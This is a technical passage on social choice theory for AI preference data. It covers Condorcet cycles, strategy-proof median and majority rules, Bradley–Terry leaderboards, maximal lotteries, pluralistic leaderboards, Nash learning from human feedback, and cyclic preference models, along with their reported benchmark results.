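Niemi's result also makes some high percentages less informative. With three items, some axis always fits at least two thirds of the voters. Each voter ranks one item last, so at least one item is last for no more than a third of them, and an axis with that item in the middle fits everyone else. A finding that 67% of voters fit one axis would therefore not be evidence of a shared axis, because 67% is about the minimum possible.

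### When people disagree about several things

A second dimension makes an unbeatable answer much harder to find. Suppose three readers care about both length and formality, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal combination. Suppose also that the three ideals form a triangle when plotted on a graph, where every answer is also a point. No point lies on all three lines along the triangle's sides, so every answer is off at least one of them. Moving the answer straight towards that line brings it closer to the two ideals on the line, so those two readers will vote for the change. Every answer therefore loses to some other answer by 2 to 1.

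Charles Plott found in 1967 a condition that an answer must meet to be unbeatable, and *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends his result to very large populations. The voters who would like to move the answer in any range of directions must be exactly balanced by voters who would like to move it in the opposite directions. The median always achieves this balance on a single line, but in two or more dimensions the balance requires a symmetry that real populations are unlikely to have.

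Without that symmetry, a single cycle can generally be expected to include virtually all points, as McKelvey (1979) proves in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*. Someone who controlled the order of votes could start at almost any point and reach almost any other through a series of majority decisions.

These results apply when every point in the space is available. A leaderboard compares only a limited list of models, and a preference dataset only a few responses. Majorities over a short list can easily be transitive even if people care about many things, as in most real elections. So the theorems do not imply that leaderboards will contain cycles, and a leaderboard without cycles is not evidence that users care about only one thing.

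The majorities involved may also be modest. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can win more than 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite, however many dimensions there are. Feld, Grofman and Miller show that a series of votes can move towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it, so realistic procedures will probably end near the centre, even though McKelvey's paths to extreme outcomes exist.

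Two dimensions can account for any cycle among three items. Elkind and colleagues show that a two-dimensional version of single-peakedness can fit every set of rankings of up to four items, and a three-dimensional version can fit every set of rankings of up to 16 items. A three-way cycle may arise because people care about both accuracy and style, but the cycle alone does not support those two dimensions over any others.

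### What a cycle means for honest voting

A common axis also makes it possible to protect a vote against manipulation. A voting rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if people may hold any rankings and at least three items can win, the only strategy-proof rule that always names one definite winner is a dictatorship, which always chooses the same person's favourite. When preferences are single-peaked, other strategy-proof rules exist.

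Suppose three readers want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words. A developer who aimed for the average would choose 300 words, and the third reader could raise this to 400 by claiming to want 900. The same false claim would not change the median, which is 200. The third reader could move the median only by claiming to want fewer than 200 words, which would make the answers shorter.

Moulin proved in 1980 that all the reasonable strategy-proof rules for a known line are variations on this idea. In Elkind and colleagues' statement of the theorem, the rule must treat all voters alike and never choose an item if there is another that everyone prefers. With n voters, every strategy-proof rule that meets these conditions takes the median of their n favourites and n − 1 fixed points on the line. Putting half the fixed points at each end gives the ordinary median, and putting them all at the short end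 selects the shortest favourite.

Choosing the Condorcet winner is also strategy-proof when the items don't lie on a line, provided a Condorcet winner always exists. Campbell and Kelly (2003) give the argument in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*. Suppose A wins when everyone is honest, and some group would prefer B. The majority who prefer A to B includes nobody from that group. That majority will still vote for A over B whatever the group reports, so B cannot become the Condorcet winner. Campbell and Kelly also prove that for an odd number of voters and a finite list of at least three items, all of which can win, this is the only strategy-proof rule apart from dictatorship.

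Their guarantee requires a Condorcet winner both in people's true preferences and in the preferences they report. It no longer applies if there is a real cycle at the top, because the rule must then choose by some other method. People can also create a cycle by lying. In the example with 100 people, the honest winner is medium. If the 35 people who favour long rank short second and medium last, short beats medium by 75 to 25, while medium still beats long and long still beats short.

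Whatever a rule does with this false cycle, it leaves an opening for someone:

| Winner chosen in the cycle | Group that could gain by lying | Their true ranking | Honest winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35 people who report long, short, medium | Long, medium, short | Medium |
| Short | 40 people who report short, medium, long | Short, long, medium | Long |
| Medium | 25 people who report medium, long, short | Medium, short, long | Short |

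In each row, one group lies and the other two report honestly. By lying, the group makes its favourite win instead of getting the result it dislikes, which honest reports would have produced. The reported rankings are the same in all three cases, so the rule cannot identify the lying group.

Knowing the line in advance prevents this manipulation. Nobody with single-peaked preferences would rank long first and medium last, and the median rule uses only people's favourites, so the 35 people still count as favouring long and medium still wins. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, prove more generally that if the rankings people can truly hold never produce a Condorcet cycle, majority rule can be extended so that groups cannot gain even by reporting rankings outside that set.

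Leaderboards do not have this protection because they rank models by Bradley–Terry scores instead of by majorities. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks items by average win rate. Suppose 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, A, C. A's average win rate is 80% and B's is 70%, so A comes first. If the 40 people falsely report B, C, A, then A's average falls to 60% while B's stays at 70%, and B comes first. All these rankings fit the line A, B, C, and majority rule would have kept A first because A still beats both rivals by 60 to 40.

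Researchers have begun to use median rules in training language models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers labelers who misreport their preferences to influence the model. Its method estimates each labeler's preferences separately and combines the estimates with a cautious form of the median. Labelers can gain less by lying as the number of comparisons grows, but the paper also finds a trade-off between encouraging honesty and producing the model that best serves the labelers overall.

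*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies strategy-proof methods in a setting where labelers report complete rankings. Its main example is random dictatorship, which selects one labeler at random and follows that labeler's preferences. No labeler has a reason to lie, whether or not the majority preferences form a cycle. However, the outcome may suit the selected labeler and displease almost everyone else.

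### Data that could test for an axis

The most direct test would be to have several hundred people rank the same five answers to one prompt. A researcher who suspects that length is the axis could write answers of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, with content as similar as possible. If preferences are single-peaked, nobody will rank one of the three middle answers last, even though people will differ in their favourite length.

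Five answers are much more informative than three. As more items are added, a smaller share of all possible rankings fits any given line:

| Number of items | Share of rankings that fit a given line |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 6 | 4% |
| 7 | 1% |

If 80% of people's rankings of the five answers fitted a line ordered by length, chance could not plausibly explain it. The researcher should choose the line before seeing the rankings, because five items can form 60 lines, and the best of them will fit more than 13% of a small sample by luck. If the line comes from the data, the researcher needs to check it on other people's rankings.

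Elkind and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds a line on which every ranking is single-peaked, or shows that none exists. Requiring every ranking to fit is too strict for human judgments, because one careless reader can rule out every line. The share of people whose rankings fit a single line is more useful. Asking each person to repeat some of the comparisons would show how many of the poor fits come from carelessness. Using several prompts would show whether people who want short answers to one question also want them to others.

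Pooled win rates allow a weaker test. On a line from short to long, everyone who prefers short to medium also prefers short to long, and everyone who prefers short to long also prefers medium to long. The win rates must therefore satisfy

(short over medium) ≤ (short over long) ≤ (medium over long)

For the 100 people, these are 40%, 40% and 65%, so the condition holds. The ordered example, with win rates of 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 0.60 for A over C, fails it whichever item goes in the middle. Its majorities are transitive, but no population with single-peaked rankings could have produced those win rates.

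Passing the test with three items is weak evidence of a single axis of disagreement, because any three win rates that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity also pass it with the best item in the middle. The same win rates could come from people who share one order of quality but sometimes make mistakes, or from people who disagree along a line and make no mistakes. Only repeated choices by the same individuals can distinguish these explanations.

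Existing datasets fall short in different ways. The human votes collected for MT-Bench, a set of 80 fixed prompts, avoid the arena's main problem because every model answers the same questions. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on rankings by LLM judges, uses 1,689 of these votes on six models, or about 113 per pair. That is enough to confirm a cycle only if all three majorities were around 58% or more. For any single prompt, there are about 1.4 votes per pair, far too few to work out anyone's ranking. Community Alignment records only each judge's favourite, which is compatible with any line.

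## What a single score reports when the data are cyclic, and what can replace it

Bradley–Terry returns one score per item even when no set of scores can reproduce the votes. The best-fitting scores make each item's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, but the predictions for individual contests can all be wrong.

The clearest case is a balanced cycle, where each pair of models gets the same number of votes and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with two thirds of them. All three models win the same number of votes in total, so they get the same score. Equal scores predict an even split for every pair, which is wrong by about 17 percentage points each time. The leaderboard would look the same if voters could see no difference between the models.

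### Average win rates decide the order

When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks items by average win rate. An item with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so it has more predicted wins, and these must match its actual wins.

Ranking models by a single score can put another model above the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats both B and C with 55% of the vote, while B beats C with 95%. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both other models, but its average win rate is 55% and B's is 70%. Bradley–Terry puts B 77 Elo points ahead of A.

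| Pair | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

Ranking B first may be defensible. These win rates could come from 100 people, of whom 50 rank A, B, C, 40 rank B, C, A, five rank B, A, C and five rank C, A, B. Forty people rank A last, but only five rank B last. A developer who wants to displease few users might choose B, although a majority would vote to replace it with A. However, the prediction that B would beat A with 61% of the vote is clearly wrong.

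The conflict cannot arise if the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and every pair has the same number of votes. Strong stochastic transitivity means that an item that beats another also does at least as well against every third item, so its average is at least as high. The example violates this condition because A does much worse against C than B does. This argument supports using single scores, since the misfit in arena votes seems to be only about two percentage points on a typical pair. Errors of that size could swap two nearly equal models but would not move a model far up or down the list.

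### When some pairs get more votes

When some pairs get more votes than others, the ranking also depends on how the votes are distributed. In the same example, A and B tie if their pair gets four times as many votes as each of the other pairs, and A comes first if it gets more than that. If nobody compares A with B, B leads A by 477 points because B did much better against C than A did. That lead corresponds to a predicted 94% win rate for B against A.

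Missing pairs can also hide a cycle completely. In a balanced cycle, the order then depends on which pair is missing. Without votes on C against A, the order is A, B, C; without A against B, it is B, C, A; and without B against C, it is C, A, B. Arena gives less weight to votes from common pairs, which corrects for uneven numbers of votes but cannot supply votes on a pair that was never compared.

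Near-copies of a model have a similar effect, because each copy adds more contests of the same kind. Suppose eight identical copies of B enter the first example and every pair gets the same number of votes. Most of each copy's contests are now draws with other copies, so its average falls to 54.4%. A's average is still 55%, so A moves into first place although no voter's preferences have changed. Lanctot and colleagues show that copies also distort predictions. In their example with win rates of 0.55, 0.52 and 0.90, A beats C 90% of the time, but Bradley–Terry predicts 78% with one copy of B and about 63% with ten.

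### Xing's reversed ranking

Xing gives an example in which Bradley–Terry ranks the second-best response first, even though all voters share the same values and every majority favours the better response. Responses A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0, and the log-odds for each pair are the difference in value multiplied by the attention voters give to that difference. The number ε is small and positive.

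| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |

Xing proves that when the log-odds are small, the Bradley–Terry fit is almost the same as the least-squares fit that splits votes into a score part and a cyclic part. The log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. The cyclic part of each is a third of that sum, 5ε/3. Subtracting it from the log-odds of A over B leaves ε − 5ε/3 = −2ε/3, so B's fitted score is higher than A's.

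The reversal can also occur when the log-odds are not tiny. With ε = 0.4, A beats both rivals 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, so A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 64%. The correct order returns once ε exceeds about 0.63, where A beats B about 65% of the time. Collecting more votes would not help, because the fitted scores converge to values that put A and B in the wrong order.

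These win rates follow the same pattern as those in the earlier example, where B was a compromise that few people disliked. Here B has no such merit, and its advantage over C is merely easier to see than A's. We therefore can't tell from a table of win rates whether ranking B first is a reasonable compromise or a mistake.

### One score that follows majorities

A leaderboard can keep one number per model and still put a Condorcet winner first. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, change only the penalty that the fitting procedure tries to minimise. For each vote, the penalty is

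1 / (1 + exp((s_winner − s_loser)/τ))

where τ controls how sharply it changes. The penalty is near zero when the winner's score is well above the loser's, and near one when it is well below. The total is therefore roughly the number of votes that the ranking contradicts. With 100 votes per pair in the first example, the order A, B, C contradicts 45 + 45 + 5 = 95 votes, while B, A, C contradicts 105.

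The paper proves that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets the highest score. Across 865 sets of rankings, the method's order differed from the order that contradicts the fewest votes on an average of at most 4.3% of pairs. However, the gaps between scores on the leaderboard lose their meaning, because the scores only order the models and don't predict win rates. The scores also don't reveal a cycle. When there is one, the method still produces a ranking, which must contradict at least one of the majorities.

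### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery replaces the ranking with probabilities, which come from a zero-sum game. Two players each choose a model without seeing the other's choice. The player whose model has the majority gains the margin, which is the winner's share of the vote minus the loser's, and the other player loses the same amount. Each model in a cycle loses to some other model, so a player who always chose the same one could be beaten. The safest strategy is to choose at random, using the lottery's probabilities.

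Suppose A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.2 and C beats A by 0.3, which correspond to win rates of 55%, 60% and 65%. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of choosing each model. The average payoffs are:

Against A: 0.3c − 0.1b

Against B: 0.1a − 0.2c

Against C: 0.2b − 0.3a

Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee an average above zero. The best strategy never averages below zero, and in this cycle it makes all three payoffs zero. The first equation gives b = 3c and the second gives a = 2c. Since the probabilities add up to one, a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6.

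Each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the highest probability because it beats C, which would otherwise be attractive for its large win over A. Choosing each model a third of the time would not be safe, because B would beat that lottery by an average of 0.033. On the same votes, Bradley–Terry instead ties B and C for first place, because both have an average win rate of 52.5%, and ranks A last.

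Adding copies of a model does not distort a maximal lottery. If a developer adds an exact copy of B, the two versions share B's probability of 1/2, and A and C keep theirs. Lanctot and colleagues also applied the repeated lottery they had used to find the cycle in early Arena votes to AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models acting as agents. Each of the first six rounds selected a single model. In the seventh, one model had a probability of 0.56 and another 0.43. A leaderboard built this way would place models that share a round at the same level.

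### How the mix of users changes the lottery

A small change in who votes can reverse a majority, and the lottery can then change abruptly. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with two invented groups. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3, all by a margin of 0.6. Spanish speakers have the same preferences, except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 0.6.

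If 51% of the pooled votes are English, model 1 beats both rivals and the lottery gives it all the probability. If the English share falls to 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the pooled majorities form a cycle. The lottery then gives models 1 and 3 about 49.5% each and model 2 1%. Average win rates barely change and rank the models 1, 2, 3 in both cases.

The jump is hard to defend if the lottery is supposed to show which models people like. At the 49% share, model 3 has an average win rate of 35% and gets only 20% of the vote against model 2, yet the lottery selects it about half the time. The lottery guarantees that no model can beat it on average, but not that the model it selects will do well against typical rivals. Sampling noise could cause the same jump, because a few votes can reverse a majority of 50.6%.

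Khalaf and colleagues respond with robust lotteries. The analyst considers a range of user mixes rather than a single fixed one, and chooses the lottery with the best worst-case result across that range. A setting controls the range, from zero, which gives the ordinary maximal lottery, to one, which protects every group separately.

In the example with two languages, full protection means choosing model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. Model 2 is included because it beats model 3, which beats model 1 among Spanish speakers. This lottery wins at least 40% of the time in either language, whatever the opponent. Always choosing model 1 would win only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

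On LMArena votes grouped by language, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. The robust lottery served the worst-served group better and the best-served groups modestly worse. It also overfit less, reducing the gap between win rates on the votes used for fitting and on the held-out votes from roughly six percentage points to two. Khalaf and colleagues found a similar trade-off on HUMAINE, a dataset that records participants' ethnic groups.

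The protection covers only the groups the analyst defines, and for LMArena the only available label was the language of the prompt. A service that already knows a user's language could give each language group its own favourite model. A robust lottery is more useful when the service must make one choice without knowing who its users will be.

### Leaderboards that represent groups

A sizeable minority may find nothing it likes near the top of a leaderboard, even when the majorities are transitive. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) want the top of the list to offer something to every large group. Under their standard, local stability, the top k models pass if no other model is preferred to all k by more than 1/k of users.

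Suppose 60% of users rank six models A, B, C, D, E, F and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. Every pairwise majority is 60 to 40, so a Bradley–Terry leaderboard shows A, B and C as the top three. The 40% prefer F to all three, and because they are more than a third of users, the top three fail the test. Replacing C with F would give both groups their favourite.

Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population, made up of ten equal groups, with exactly the same win rate for every pair. Everyone's favourite in that population is A, B or C, so the same top three serve people well. No method that uses only win rates can distinguish the two populations. Bradley–Terry and maximal lotteries, for example, put A first in both. A leaderboard meant to represent groups needs comparisons of several pairs from the same user.

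A cycle does not rule out this kind of representation. In Condorcet's example with three equal groups, any pair of items is locally stable, because only a third of the people prefer the missing item to both.

The proposed method builds the list in rounds, each time looking for models that suit users poorly served by earlier choices. The number of comparisons it needs from each user grows roughly in proportion to k. Its theoretical guarantee is weak because it allows the share of users who prefer some outside model to reach about 16 times the limit of 1/k. For a top ten, that is more than 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The guarantee for a full ranking is even weaker.

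The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues built artificial users from LMArena votes on 20 models, giving each of the 20 largest prompt categories its own Bradley–Terry ranking and adding random variation. When users closely followed the ranking for their category, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed at the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, it failed only at the top five. Both versions of the new method passed at every length. However, each simulated user has only one kind of task, whereas a real person may ask for both code and poems. The failures therefore show that a single ranking can neglect some kinds of prompt, but they are weaker evidence that it neglects actual people.

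### From rewards to Nash learning

A leaderboard can print equal scores and leave the choice to its readers. Training a language model forces a choice, because the model has to produce some response. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If training fully succeeds, the probability of a response is proportional to

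(starting probability) × exp(reward / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer one of them, so their Bradley–Terry rewards differ by 0.405. With τ = 1, the model produces the preferred response 60% of the time. With τ = 0.1 it does so 98% of the time.

A small τ also makes the result of a cycle arbitrary. The three responses in a balanced cycle should have equal rewards, but noise in training will leave small differences, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out. If one response ends up 0.1 ahead of the other two and τ is 0.02, the model will produce it about 99% of the time, although people's preferences give no reason to favor it.

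Reward training also favours options with high average win rates. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins seven of its ten comparisons and blue wins six, so red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. Blue would get the highest reward if green were not an option.

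Xiao and colleagues (2025) study when reward-based training respects majorities. Strong stochastic transitivity ensures that it does if each pair gets equally many votes and the reward model fits the votes as well as possible, for the same reason as on a leaderboard. The colour example violates strong stochastic transitivity because blue beats red with 60% of the vote but gets a smaller share against green than red does.

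Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces rewards with a preference model. This model reads two responses and predicts how likely people are to choose one over the other. Two language models then compete to produce the responses that people would prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can improve by changing only its own behaviour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery over responses.

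Liu and colleagues show that, if there are no exact ties and the penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour is negligible, the resulting model varies its responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beats all the others. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is unique and the model always produces that response, even when the responses below it form a cycle. If there is none, the model gives positive probability to at least three responses.

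Liu and colleagues argue that mixing responses can preserve minority preferences, but the method does this only as a side effect. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, it always produces that response, even though 49% prefer the other. Even in a cycle, each response's probability depends on the margins between responses, not on how many people favour it. In practice, developers keep some penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, which makes these outcomes less extreme.

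### Preference models that can represent cycles

Nash learning needs a model that can predict cyclic preferences. The simplest kind takes two responses as input together, but comparing every pair requires a lot of computation when there are many responses, since a hundred responses form 4,950 pairs. The model's prediction may also depend on which response comes first.

The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues avoids both problems by reading each response once and giving it a vector, which is a list of numbers, instead of a single reward. With two numbers, x and y, the log-odds that response i beats response j follow the same formula as the disc decomposition for arena votes:

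x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j

Swapping the two responses changes only the sign of their score (skew symmetry), so their win rates against each other add up to 100%. Three points evenly spaced around a circle of radius one form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. With longer vectors, the score is a sum of several such terms, and with enough terms the model can represent any table of win rates.

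Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that, with two numbers per response, the model cannot represent a response that beats all three members of a cycle. The members surround the origin, so they cannot all lie in the half of the plane that one response beats. Longer vectors can represent such a response, but at any fixed length they still cannot do so for some cycles.

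Huang and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches:

log-odds = (reward of i − reward of j) + cyclic term

A response with a large enough reward can beat every member of any cycle. A test of this used artificial preferences among four responses, three in a cycle and one that beats them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned the best response, which appears in half of the six pairs. It then rose towards 100% for the models that also learned the cycle. The combined model learned faster than a general preference model with four numbers per response, and a general preference model with two numbers per response never learned the cycle.

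The two terms resemble the score part and cyclic part of the Hodge decomposition, but training does not separate them cleanly. They separate cleanly only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model, whose vectors all had length one, the average was about (0.13, −0.51). The cyclic term evidently included some of the ordinary ranking, so its size does not measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

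### Measured gains over a single reward

Both groups compared their models with Bradley–Terry reward models trained on the same data. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, which test whether a model prefers the better response. For the new models, it shows the best result among the vector lengths the researchers tried.

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Combined model |
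|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The largest gain, 7.4 points for the small model on RewardBench, shrank to half a point on the newer benchmark. For the larger model, the general preference model had no advantage on that benchmark. The combined model scored 0.9 to 1.2 points higher than the stronger of the other two, but minor design choices mattered about as much. Removing the limit on vector length from one version of the larger model raised its average by 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues also stress the larger model's lead on questions with several equally good answers, 74.5% against 73.5%. The published percentages fit a set of 102 questions, which would make the lead one question.

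RewardBench and RewardBench 2 cannot show that modelling cycles helps, because a model that gives each response a single reward could answer every question correctly. In RewardBench the model picks the better of two responses, and in RewardBench 2 it mostly picks the best of four. The extra numbers per response may just make the model easier to train.

Zhang and colleagues also used their preference models to train Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the results with its own responses on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled figures correct for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses. Two training methods, SPPO and GPO, gave these results after three rounds:

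| Preference model and training method | Raw win rate: Bradley–Terry | Raw win rate: general | Length-controlled: Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The general preference model has a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate in every row. Its responses were 17% to 65% longer, so length probably explains much of the raw gain.

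Huang and colleagues report better length-controlled results. The language model trained with their 2B preference model reached 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it reached 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for training with Bradley–Terry rewards. For the larger Gemma 2 9B, the length-controlled rate was 52.2%, compared with 48.8% with Bradley–Terry.

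Part of the improvement came from a schedule that changes the two terms' weights between rounds. In round t, the reward difference has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term has weight 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic term therefore has no weight in the first round, and by the third and last round its weight is 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the reward difference. On AlpacaEval, this schedule beat fixed equal weights by 1.75 points, so the best result came from training that relied mostly on the single reward.
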